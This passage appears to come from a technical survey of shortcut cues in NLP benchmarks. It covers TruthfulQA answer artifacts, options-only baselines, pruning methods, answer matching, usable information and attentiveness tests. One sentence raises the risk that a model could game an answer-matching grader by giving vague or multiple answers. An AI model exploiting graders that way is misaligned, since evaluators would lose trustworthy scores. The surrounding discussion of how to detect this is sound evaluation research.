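Nagarajan and colleagues call the cause a geometric skew. In the data they examined, fitting more items with the reliable features required larger coefficients. A classifier can avoid much of this increase by using the cue for the majority and the reliable features only for the few exceptions. Duplicating or reweighting items leaves the skew in place because neither changes where the items lie.

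### What a model learns early in training

Training usually stops long before a model reaches the max-margin solution. Nagarajan and colleagues show that a cue can influence the model in the meantime even when that solution would ignore it. At the start, all items have roughly the same loss, so they all affect the first updates about equally. If the cue agrees with the label on a share p of the items, these updates change its coefficient in proportion to

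p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The difference between how often the cue is right and how often it is wrong is 0.8 when the cue is right 90% of the time and 0 when it is right half the time. Later updates can reverse the cue's early influence, but they become smaller as the loss falls. In the linear models that Nagarajan and colleagues analysed, the cue's influence relative to the reliable features declines roughly as 1 / ln(t), where t is the training time. At that rate, halving the influence late in training requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

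Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. Reweighting helps here because, if the cue-conflicting items have the same total weight as the cue-aligned ones, their opposite effects on the cue's coefficient cancel from the start. Reweighting can therefore remove this cause of reliance on a cue while leaving the geometric skew untouched. Serrano and colleagues found weaker but persistent evidence of bias on SNLI, which fits this pattern, although they did not test this explanation.

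In image experiments, Nagarajan and colleagues made copies of the same pictures, some with the cue agreeing with the label and some with it disagreeing, so that the data had neither skew. Duplicating the cue-aligned copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one made the networks rely more on the cue. In one experiment, the network trained without the duplicates was still somewhat sensitive to changes in the cue. The researchers suspect that this sensitivity had other causes, specific to how neural networks learn.

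Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, measured gradients as a network trained on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Mentions of demographic groups are a cue in these data. A comment's gradient indicates how strongly it pushes the network to change. The average gradient from cue-aligned comments soon fell close to zero, because the network already labelled them confidently. Most of the data then contributed little to further learning. The gradient from cue-conflicting comments started high and declined later, which is consistent with the network memorising them.

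They compared this kind of network with a generative classifier, which learns to predict the words of a comment given its label. To classify a new comment, it chooses the label under which the text is most probable. Learning one cue cannot reduce its loss to almost nothing, because it also has to predict all the other words. Its gradients stayed similar for both kinds of comment.

With the same architecture and number of parameters, the generative classifier was 61.4% accurate on the group of comments where it scored lowest, compared with 35.7% for the ordinary classifier. Its overall accuracy was lower, at 79.8% compared with 91.4%. Puli and colleagues also changed the training method instead of the data. They used losses that discourage very large margins, and raised accuracy on the lowest-scoring group in CivilComments from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9%.

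## Shortcuts in the answer options of multiple-choice benchmarks

If every question has one right option and one wrong one, the labels are balanced, and shuffling the options stops their position from being a cue. But their wording can still be a cue. TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions, has 790 questions in its two-option version. Namjoo and colleagues found that 25% of its right answers start with a negation such as "No" or "Nothing", compared with 6% of its wrong ones. Hedging words such as "probably" are also slightly more common in the right answers, which average 9.4 words, compared with 8.6 for the wrong ones.

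Suppose a model ignores the questions. If exactly one option opens with a negation, it picks that option, and otherwise it guesses. Its accuracy is

0.5 + (0.25 − 0.06) / 2 = 0.595.

The skew comes partly from the subject matter. When a question asks what will happen to someone who defies a superstition, the correct answer is usually that nothing will. The word "nothing" appears in 61 of the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

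### Two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA

OpenAI's *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. When models wrote their own answers, the best was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The paper also introduced a multiple-choice version with one right option and usually four or five wrong ones. Many of the wrong options paraphrased one another because they were originally written to help grade free-form answers.

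Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, studied 256 of the multiple-choice questions and found two rules that work without the question:

- Rule out any option that implies another. Only one option can be right, so "Jesus turned water into wine" must be wrong if another option is that water can be turned into wine.
- Pick the odd one out. If most options predict that people who stare at their reflection in a lake will fall in, drown or die, the option that nothing happens stands out.

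Always picking the odd one out would score 73%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. Applying whichever rule left fewer options, then guessing among them, would score 79.6%, although a labelling error may have made this figure slightly too high. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 66.6% when it applied the rules without seeing the questions. GPT-4 had scored 60% at its release when it could see the questions.

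*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* describes a two-option version of the benchmark, created in response to shortcuts in the original answer options. Each question pairs the right answer with a wrong one that expresses the relevant misconception and, where possible, resembles the right answer in format and length. With only one wrong option, a model can't find the right answer by ruling out paraphrases or picking the odd one out.

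The makers also argue that earlier results are probably valid. If models had been using the extra options to narrow down the answer, capable models should have done better with more options, but nearly all did better with two. This is good evidence against heavy use of the rules but not against moderate use. A model that used the rules to raise its guessing accuracy from 22% to 45% would still score higher with two options, where blind guessing is right half the time.

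### Training a model on the options alone

The two-option version removed the shortcuts that Turner and Kurzeja described but left others. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right option without seeing the question. If a benchmark had no training set, they trained on half of its items and tested on the other half. The table shows percentage accuracy.

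| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50 | 83 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51 |

On HellaSwag, a small model can choose the correct ending for most questions without reading the context. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag intended to remove such problems. When given only the answer options, models that were prompted but not trained on them scored lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but a model trained on the options scored higher.

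Adding wrong options does not necessarily stop a model from answering correctly without the question. MMLU consists largely of exam questions with four options, and MMLU-Pro uses GPT-4 Turbo to raise the number to ten. Random guessing then scores 10% instead of 25%, but the model's score when shown only the options hardly changed. On MMMU-Pro, which asks about images, the model scored 51% from the options alone.

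These scores do not show which cues the model used. Many of TruthfulQA's options are complete statements, such as that watermelon seeds pass through the digestive system, so a model may recognise the true one from world knowledge without seeing the question.

### An audit with six surface features

Namjoo and colleagues limited their audit to features that carry almost no such knowledge. For each of the 1,580 answers in the two-option version, they recorded:

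- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- its rate of hedging words
- its number of words
- the average length of its words
- the share of its words that are distinct

They used these features to train a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. On pairs it had not seen in training, it labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly. Its AUC was 0.715, meaning it would rank a random right answer above a random wrong one 71.5% of the time. Removing the two negation features lowered the AUC to 0.592, while removing hedging lowered it only to 0.707.

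To reduce this leakage, they developed a pruning method called Audit-Prune:

1. Score each pair by how strongly it reinforces the cues that the classifier uses.
2. Remove the pair with the highest score, retrain the classifier and recalculate the scores.
3. Repeat until the AUC is at or below a chosen limit, here 0.53.
4. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that leave the AUC within the limit.

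The score for pair i is

b_i = Σ_f |β_f| · |Δz_{i,f}| · s_{i,f}.

Here β_f is the classifier's weight for feature f. Δz_{i,f} is the right answer's value for that feature minus the wrong answer's, divided by the feature's standard deviation in the dataset. The last term, s_{i,f}, is 1 if this difference has the same sign as the average difference across the dataset, and 0 otherwise.

One example is the question "Can water be turned into wine?", with the right answer "No, water cannot be turned into wine" and the wrong answer "Yes, Jesus turned water into wine". The example assumes that right answers in the dataset have slightly longer words on average. The standard deviations and weights in the table are invented for illustration.

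| Feature | Right | Wrong | Standard deviation | Δz | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a negation | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Negations | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.00 |
| Hedging rate | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Words | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Average word length | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Share of distinct words | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

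Nearly all of the 2.30 score comes from negation. Word length adds nothing because this pair goes against the dataset's general pattern. If the wrong answer had contained the negations instead, those two rows would also have added nothing, and the pair would probably have survived. Pruning balances a cue by keeping the pairs that conflict with it.

### What remained after pruning

Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had removed and then restored. The AUC fell to 0.528, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.503 to 0.557. It fell this far only when Namjoo and colleagues recalculated the scores after each removal. When they scored the pairs only once and removed them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

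They also applied AFLite, which removes items whose labels simple classifiers can predict from a network's embeddings. At 476 pairs, the AUC was 0.603 after AFLite and 0.715 after random removal. This comparison favours Audit-Prune, because it pruned using the same six features that were used to measure the result. AFLite may have removed other cues that these features do not capture.

Some cues can survive pruning. No wrong answer in the full dataset contains "nothing", so any answer in the pruned set with that word must be right. The audit counts all negations together, so right answers with "nothing" can offset wrong answers with "no" or "not", making the total balanced even though the individual words are not.

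Pruning also changed the mix of subjects. Only 6 of 22 questions about superstitions remained, compared with 12 of 13 about advertising. Still, 14 open models ranked in much the same order on the pruned set as on the full benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.915. Random subsets of the same size had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full benchmark.

### Reversing the cues

Namjoo and colleagues then tested whether training on the pruned set made classifiers rely less on the cues. They used a language model to write two new test sets of 131 pairs each, and checked the answers themselves. In the reversed set, the wrong answer opens with a negation, contains a hedge and is longer than the right answer, which is a plain statement. For example, a wrong answer about juice cleanses begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". They told the language model to ignore such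 features when writing the natural set.

They trained nine logistic regression classifiers, each on the embeddings of a different pretrained network, to distinguish TruthfulQA's right answers from its wrong ones. The training data was either all 790 pairs or the 476 that remained after pruning. The table shows the percentage of new pairs in which the classifier scored the right answer higher, for six of these classifiers and for the one based on the six surface features.

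| Classifier | Reversed, full training set | Reversed, pruned | Natural, full training set | Natural, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 45.0 | 63.4 | 61.1 |
| BGE-large | 34.4 | 45.8 | 64.9 | 60.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 67.2 |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8 | 73.3 | 53.4 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 57.3 | 61.1 | 58.8 |
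| Six surface features | 0.0 | 0.0 | 59.5 | 67.9 |

On the reversed set, pruning significantly improved five of the nine network-based classifiers, the first five in the table. The smaller training set does not explain the gains, since the Llama classifier averaged only 24.2% when trained on random sets of 476 pairs, compared with 45.0% after pruning. That score is still below chance, but with 131 pairs it is only a little more than one standard error below 50%. On the natural set, none of the nine changed significantly.

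The classifier based on surface features got every reversed pair wrong even after pruning had brought its AUC close to chance. The test depends only on which of two answers gets the higher score, so even a tiny weight can decide the outcome. If pruning cuts the weight for each negation from 0.8 to 0.02 and nothing else distinguishes the answers, the classifier still always prefers the one with more negations. This preference would be right about half the time in the pruned data, but it is always wrong in the reversed set. An AUC near 0.5 therefore shows that the cues barely predict the answers in that dataset, but a classifier trained on it may still use them.

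The surface classifier's score on the natural set also rose after pruning, from 59.5% to 67.9%. So even when the language model was instructed to ignore surface features, its right and wrong answers still differed in those features.

### The same features in other benchmarks

Namjoo and colleagues ran the same six-feature audit on 13 other datasets. The table shows the AUC for some of them.

| Dataset | What the texts are | AUC |
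|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | accurate and hallucinated answers | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | accurate and hallucinated medical answers | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | true and false answers | 0.715 |
| FEVER | claims to check against evidence | 0.578 |
| VitaminC | claims to check against evidence | 0.550 |
| BoolQ | yes/no questions | 0.525 |
| PIQA | solutions to everyday physical problems | 0.509 |

HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise a hallucinated answer, one with made-up or incorrect content. Its hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3. Turner and Kurzeja found that a length limit of 27 characters classifies 93.3% of these answers correctly, compared with 62.6% for GPT-3.5. Without the features for length and regularity of wording, the AUC falls to 0.544. HaluBench has the same problem because it takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval. On those items,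 the six features give an AUC of 0.971.

A low AUC in this table is less informative than a high one. SNLI's AUC is only 0.591, although a simple hypothesis-only classifier labels its items correctly about twice as often as guessing would. The six features do not include cues such as "sleeping" or "cat". Namjoo and colleagues designed the features with TruthfulQA in mind, and they do not claim that a low AUC shows a dataset to be free of shortcuts.

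### When the options reveal the question

A model can also succeed without the question by using the knowledge that the benchmark tests. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models only the options from ARC (school science questions), MMLU and HellaSwag, together with a few solved examples. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases, by as much as 33 points. The researchers tested three possible explanations:

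- Memorisation. They gave the models the question but made all the options identical, blank or absent, so that only a model that remembered the answer could give the right letter. Accuracy barely exceeded the baseline, and in only one case.
- Cues in single options. They showed the models one option at a time. On ARC and MMLU, this worked less well than showing all four together, so the models must have been comparing options. On HellaSwag, two models did better with single options, perhaps because its machine-written endings are recognisable by themselves.
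- Guessing the question. They had each model write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. This was about as accurate as choosing directly on ARC and MMLU. They examined 43 cases in which LLaMA-2 had written an answerable question and picked the right option. In 42% of these, the question meant the same as the original.

Inferring the missing question takes skill, but Balepur and colleagues conclude that it cannot account for all of the models' success. Later models seem to infer the question more often. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models, some of which write out their reasoning before they answer. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC when it saw only the options.

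They read the written reasoning of three models and sorted it by strategy. Some of the reasoning relied on shallow cues, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns among the options or tried to guess the question. On ARC items where a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time when it chose the right option, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong one. Reasoning that used shallow cues was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

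This evidence is useful only if the written reasoning reflects how the model chose. Balepur and colleagues tested this in several ways, including by planting cues in the options and checking whether the models mentioned them. The models passed, but the researchers still treat the reasoning only as soft evidence. They also cannot rule out that a model had seen some of the questions in training, though none of the guessed questions matched an original word for word.

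An item that a model can answer from its options alone is not necessarily faulty. *BenchMarker* (2026) separates items with real shortcuts from items that models merely answer correctly without the question. Models were much more accurate on items that they could answer from the options alone, but slightly less accurate on items with real shortcuts. Removing every item that models can answer without the question could delete good questions that happen to be easy.

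Removing questions that one model can answer from the options alone may still leave shortcuts that a stronger model can use. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) filtered 11,990 four-option questions from an official exam for Ukrainian judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options of each question, in eight random orders, and removed the question if Haiku chose correctly at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, below the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

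The exam's options often contain legal content that a knowledgeable reader can judge without seeing the question. In one item, the right option says that children may perform "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various", which is not the law's wording. Ovcharov found no such problem in LEXam, another legal benchmark, where the options are references such as "i and iii" to statements in the question. He also found that favoring one letter can produce a high score. Llama 3.1 8B reached 29.2% without the questions by choosing A 92% of the time, because A was right slightly more often than the other letters.

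### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options and grading by answer matching. A model receives only the question and writes an answer, and a second model decides whether this answer means the same thing as the reference answer. The second model does not have to solve the problem itself.

To test this, they measured how well different grading methods agreed with a reliable check of each free-form answer. They used Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On difficult problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark whose answers a program can check, the results were:

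| Grading method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with a small model (Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| A large model (DeepSeek V3) judging without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Most errors in multiple-choice grading came from giving credit to models that could not produce the answer themselves. Chandak and colleagues also compared the methods with human grading on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. When recent models did the answer matching, their grades agreed with human grades about as closely as human graders agreed with one another.

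When the answer options were removed from the GPQA-Diamond questions suited to free-form answers, accuracy fell by more than 20% across the models tested, and the best model scored about 60%. Several models also changed rank, so the multiple-choice format had not raised every score by the same amount. Answer matching cost no more to run than multiple choice. Models wrote longer responses when given options, which offset most or all of the cost of using a second model to match answers.

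The greater drawback of answer matching is that many multiple-choice questions cannot be used. Without their options, they are too vague or have several correct answers. After Chandak and colleagues removed these, fewer than half of the questions remained, and a larger share of them came from science and mathematics. Benchmark makers could rewrite the vague questions or list several reference answers, but both take work. Answer matching is also unsuitable for tasks such as translation, summarisation and programming, which have too many good answers to list.

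A model might also learn to exploit the grader, for example by giving a vague answer or several answers. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a model that does well only under answer matching can be treated with suspicion. Answer matching also does not remove cues in the question itself. If "yes" is usually the right answer to questions that begin in a certain way, as it was in the first version of VQA, a model can still learn to write "yes".

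## Measuring the shortcuts that remain

Once dataset makers have balanced a benchmark, they need to find out what is left. Three quantities are easy to confuse:

- cue strength, or how well a cue predicts the label in the data
- reliance, or how much a trained model's answers depend on the cue
- score dependence, or how much of the model's score comes from the cue

Suppose that every item in a two-label test contains a certain cue. Model A answers 90% of the cue-aligned items correctly and 60% of the cue-conflicting ones. If a is the share of cue-aligned items, its score is

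0.9a + 0.6(1 − a) = 0.6 + 0.3a.

Model B does not use the cue and scores 78% on both kinds of item. The table shows percentage accuracy for the two models and for a rule that uses only the cue.

| Cue-aligned items | Cue rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 84 | 78 |
| 60% | 60 | 78 | 78 |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 78 |
| 20% | 20 | 66 | 78 |

Model A relies on the cue equally in every row, even the third, where the cue predicts nothing. Its scores on the two kinds of item always differ by 30 points. Compared with the third row, the cue raises its overall score by nine points in the first row and lowers it by nine in the last. The models' ranking reverses when 60% of the items are cue-aligned. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which tests how well AI judges find the error in a record of an agent's actions, reports the mix of items at which pairs of methods switch rank and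 how far that mix is from the benchmark's actual one.

The same paper compares each judge with a predictor that uses only cues, and counts losses as well as gains. In the first row, Model A gains 12 points over this predictor by answering 60% of the cue-conflicting items correctly, but loses 8 points by getting 10% of the cue-aligned items wrong, for a net advantage of 4 points. Measuring accuracy only on the cue-conflicting items would miss the loss.

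### What a partial-input baseline can miss

Partial-input baselines measure how well one part of an item predicts the label. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built datasets that defeat such baselines but are trivial for a model given the whole item. For one dataset, they made three copies of each SNLI item, one for each label, and replaced each copy's premise with the name of that copy's label. A hypothesis-only model can only guess, while a full model can get the answer from the premise.

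A premise-only model would expose that trick, so Feng and colleagues also hid the label across both sentences. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and the combination determined the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
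| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears once under each label, so the table has single-word balance. If the items contain only code words, neither partial-input baseline can beat chance. A model that receives both words can memorise the nine combinations and score 100%.

Feng and colleagues then looked for such cues in the real SNLI. A BERT model scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it was also given the last noun of the premise. The gain equals 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of these items, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the extra word is "camera". Similar training items describe children smiling at cameras, and the model correctly answered "contradiction". Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word seems useless to a person. That is debatable, since people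 tend to smile for photographs, but the model still lacked the premise's description of the boy.

A baseline that sees only part of the input and scores at chance rules out only the cues that this model could learn from that part. The dataset may still contain cues in the combination of parts, or cues that a stronger model could learn.

### Training on the test set

Many benchmarks consist only of test items, so they provide no separate data for training a partial-input baseline. An auditor can use the test items instead, through cross-validation. The auditor divides them into k groups called folds, trains a classifier on all but one fold, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this for each fold. Each prediction then comes from a classifier that was not trained on that item.

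Namjoo and colleagues describe how Brown and colleagues (2026) repeatedly applied a k-fold test to only the text of image and video benchmarks and pruned items. In their own six-feature audit of TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues used five folds and kept both answers to each question in the same fold, so that the classifier could not train on one answer and be tested on the other.

Keeping related items in the same fold matters even more for mirrored items. If one item of a mirrored pair is in the training folds and the other is in the test fold, the classifier has been trained on the shared text with the opposite label. It may then score below chance, which could hide a cue elsewhere in the items.

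A result near chance is also less reassuring when the benchmark is small. With 400 two-option questions, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the audit could easily miss a cue that raises accuracy by two or three points. The classifier has only a few hundred items to learn from, while a language model may have learned the same cue from much more text. A high score shows how much the cues help a model trained to find them, but not whether any other model uses them.

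### Usable information

Accuracy is a coarse measure of cue strength because it ignores how confident a model is, and because the score for guessing varies between datasets. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure in bits how much a family of models V can learn about the label Y from an input X. The family might be every model that fine-tuning BERT could produce. The usable information is

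I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Both terms are averages of −log₂ p, where p is the probability a model gives to the correct label. H_V(Y) is the lowest average that any model in the family can reach with an empty input, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average with X as the input. To estimate them, researchers fine-tune one model on empty inputs and another on X, then average −log₂ p over held-out items for each model.

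With three equally common labels, H_V(Y) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the model that sees X always gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, H_V(Y | X) is about 0.32 bits, so X provides 1.26 bits of usable information.

The input can be any part or altered version of an item, so researchers can compare cues on one scale. The table shows the average number of bits per item that BERT could use in SNLI.

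| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 |
| Both sentences, words shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 |
| Words that both sentences share | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.298 |
| Premise only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 |

The hypothesis alone provides nearly half of the information in the complete item. Shuffling the words costs only about 0.07 bits on average, so SNLI hardly tests whether BERT can use word order. (The average for one label can be slightly negative, which means that the model did worse with the input than without it.)

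A conditional version measures what X adds to some information B that the model already has:

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B and X).

If B is the hypothesis and X the premise, the averages above give about 1.19 − 0.57 = 0.62 bits for SNLI. Ethayarajh and colleagues used the conditional version on a hate-speech dataset. A list of 50 potentially offensive words provided 0.490 of the 0.724 bits available to BERT. Given the overall sentiment of each post, the words still provided 0.482 bits, so their predictive power does not come from marking a post as negative.

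Zero usable information means that this family of models, with this much training data, could not use the input to predict the label, though the input may still contain information about it. For example, encrypting the text would preserve all its information but make it useless to BERT, while a model that could decrypt it could use the cue again. A positive value does not distinguish an artifact from legitimate evidence, since the words that two sentences share are both a cue and part of the task.

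### Whether a full model ignores the context

A strong partial-input baseline shows that a model could do well without the rest of the item. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a RoBERTa model trained on complete SNLI items ignored the premise. They chose test items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, then kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. In one item, the hypothesis says that a girl is riding her ox in a desert, and the new premise places the ox in the Sahara instead of a green field.

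There were 50 edited items for each change of label. The table shows RoBERTa's percentage accuracy on them.

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

RoBERTa's accuracy averaged about 73% with the edited premises, compared with 16% for the word-counting model, so RoBERTa was clearly using the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger report accuracy consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% on neutral items turned into entailments. RoBERTa scored 91% on the ordinary test set, and cues in the hypotheses may explain part of the 18-point difference, though the edited premises may also be harder. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that the hypothesis sometimes misleads RoBERTa.

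Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They take items that a model has labelled as entailment or contradiction and replace the premise with one from a random other item. The new pair is almost always unrelated, so the model should switch to neutral. The attentiveness score is the share of answers that change, averaged over five random replacements. The researchers left out SNLI because the new pair was neutral in only 70% of the cases they checked by hand. SNLI's captions describe similar people so often that two unrelated sentences may seem to be about the same person.

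They applied the test to 12 fine-tuned models and compared the results with partial-input baselines on the same data.

| Data | Partial-input model's lead over majority baseline | Full models' attentiveness |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | up to 10.5 points | 97.0% to 100% |
| MultiNLI | up to 26.3 points | 46.9% to 81.8% |
| Three reading comprehension datasets | 32.4 to 71.4 points | above 95% |

The strength of a cue poorly predicted how much models relied on it. Reading comprehension had the strongest partial-input baselines, but models given the full input still changed their answers when the passage no longer fitted the question. On MultiNLI, these models often kept the same answer whatever the premise.

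A model's accuracy can also rise while its reliance on shortcuts grows. When Elazar and colleagues added more solved MultiNLI examples to the prompt for a version of GPT-3, the model's accuracy rose but its attentiveness fell, from 92.9% with no examples to 62.0% with three for each label. They suggest that the model may have memorised some of the benchmark, which would help on the original pairs but not on the random ones.

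VQA v2 was balanced to make models use the images, but the model BLIP changed its answer only 65.1% of the time when it received a different image, compared with 89.6% when it received a different question. By Elazar and colleagues' own definition, this means BLIP attended less to the images than to the text, although they write that models attended more to the images. The old answer was still right for four of 25 replaced images checked by hand, so a perfect model would have changed its answer about 84% of the time when the image changed.

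High attentiveness does not rule out a word-overlap shortcut. Randomly paired sentences share few words, so a model that predicts entailment from overlap would also switch its label to neutral. When Elazar and colleagues added random pairs to the training data of T5-large, a pretrained model, its attentiveness on MultiNLI rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, but its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The model may only have learned to recognise unrelated sentences. The test also leaves out every item that a model first labels neutral.

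### Contrast sets and accuracy gaps

A contrast set is a group of small variations on one test item, most of which have a different correct label from the original. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that dataset makers write these variations themselves, because they know best what the test should measure. In an example from NLVR2, a sentence says that two matching chow dogs are face to face in one of two photographs. The dataset makers edit the sentence to describe cats, three dogs or dogs of different colours, or they replace a photograph. Each change makes the sentence false.

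The consistency score is the share of contrast sets in which a model answers every item correctly. When a task has only two labels, each set should include the original item. Edits that change the label all produce the same new label, so a model could get them all right by always giving that label.

Consistency falls as sets get larger, even without a shortcut. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get every item right in about 66% (0.9⁴) of sets of four. Comparing accuracy on edited and original items avoids this problem. Gardner and colleagues found drops of up to 25% on contrast sets for ten datasets. For many of the datasets, writing about 1,000 edited items took about a week of one person's work.

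"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" says that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A model that fails one does not handle that part of the task correctly, but a model that passes may still fail on a variation that nobody wrote. The experts edited the test examples without seeing a model's answers, so the edits don't target one model's weaknesses, but they are still not exhaustive.

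Comparing accuracy on existing cue-aligned and cue-conflicting items requires no new text, but the two groups may differ in difficulty, which can hide or exaggerate the cue's effect. Suppose that a model without the cue would score 70% on the aligned items and 90% on the conflicting ones. If the cue raises the first score by ten points and lowers the second by ten, both become 80% and the gap disappears. A gap near zero therefore rules out strong reliance on the cue only if the groups are otherwise equally difficult and contain enough items. With 25 cue-conflicting items and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about nine points. Serrano and colleagues' permutation test addresses the problem of small samples, but not differences in difficulty.

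### Looking for the cue inside the model

Joshi and colleagues used a simple classifier, called a probe, to look for a cue in a model's internal representations. If the probe detects the cue, the representations contain it in an accessible form, but the model's answers may still not depend on it.

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found that debiasing methods, which aim to stop models from relying on a bias, can make that bias easier to extract from the models' internal representations. A model may therefore still encode a biased cue even when its answers rely on it less. This may be because a model has to detect a cue to discount it.

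Removing what a probe finds can also damage the model, as Joshi and colleagues saw with word overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions in BERT's representations that corresponded to cues it had been using, and its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about 15 points.

If a probe fails to find a cue, that rules out only the kinds of encoding the probe can detect. A linear probe, for example, may miss a cue that the model encodes as a nonlinear combination of features, and a later layer might still use that cue.

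### Proposing cues and editing them out

A more direct way to test whether a model relies on a cue is to change the cue while keeping the correct label the same. For Feder and colleagues' imagined hospital classifier f, X(z) is the text that a doctor at hospital z would have written about the same diagnosis. If f ignores hospital style, it should give the same prediction f(X(z)) for every z. Researchers can't observe all these versions of a text, so they have to approximate them by editing.

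UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's method, automates both the search for cues and the editing. On MultiNLI, it worked as follows:

1. A language model read batches of items without their labels and proposed surface patterns. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any item. This produced 625 candidates.
2. The language model repaired faulty code with feedback from a second one, and the program merged patterns that were nearly the same. This left 172.
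3. The program kept patterns that predicted a label in one part of the data and again in another, then selected the ten best.
4. It checked the classifier on items that contained a pattern but had a different label from the usual one. A pattern passed if the classifier predicted the usual label more often on these items than on items without the pattern.
5. GPT-4o edited out the pattern. The code confirmed that it had gone, and a different language model checked that the label had not changed.

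The effect of an edit is

Δp = p(usual label | edited item) − p(usual label | original item).

A model counts as using a pattern if the average Δp is clearly negative and statistically significant. Removing an overlap of more than two words between premise and hypothesis lowered the probability of entailment by 15.0 points on average. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points.

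The fourth step flagged all ten patterns for both BERT and RoBERTa, including those that the editing test then rejected. The fourth step compares different items, so other properties of those items may explain why it flagged more patterns than the editing test did.

Three of the four negative results for RoBERTa make large effects unlikely, because the average effects were under three points and the confidence intervals included zero. The fourth, for the combination of "always" or "every" with "never" or "no", is less conclusive. This pattern also failed for BERT, but its reported average effect was −7.4 points, almost the same as for negation. Only 1% of contradictions contain the pattern, so the test may have had too few items to confirm a real effect.

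Positive results can also be misleading. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, six had changed the correct label. A model that responded correctly to such edits would appear to be using the cue. In the worst case, these edits could lower the average probability by six points, close to the 6.7 points that was the smallest effect counted as use. When an item contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so Δp may overstate the effect of any one of them.

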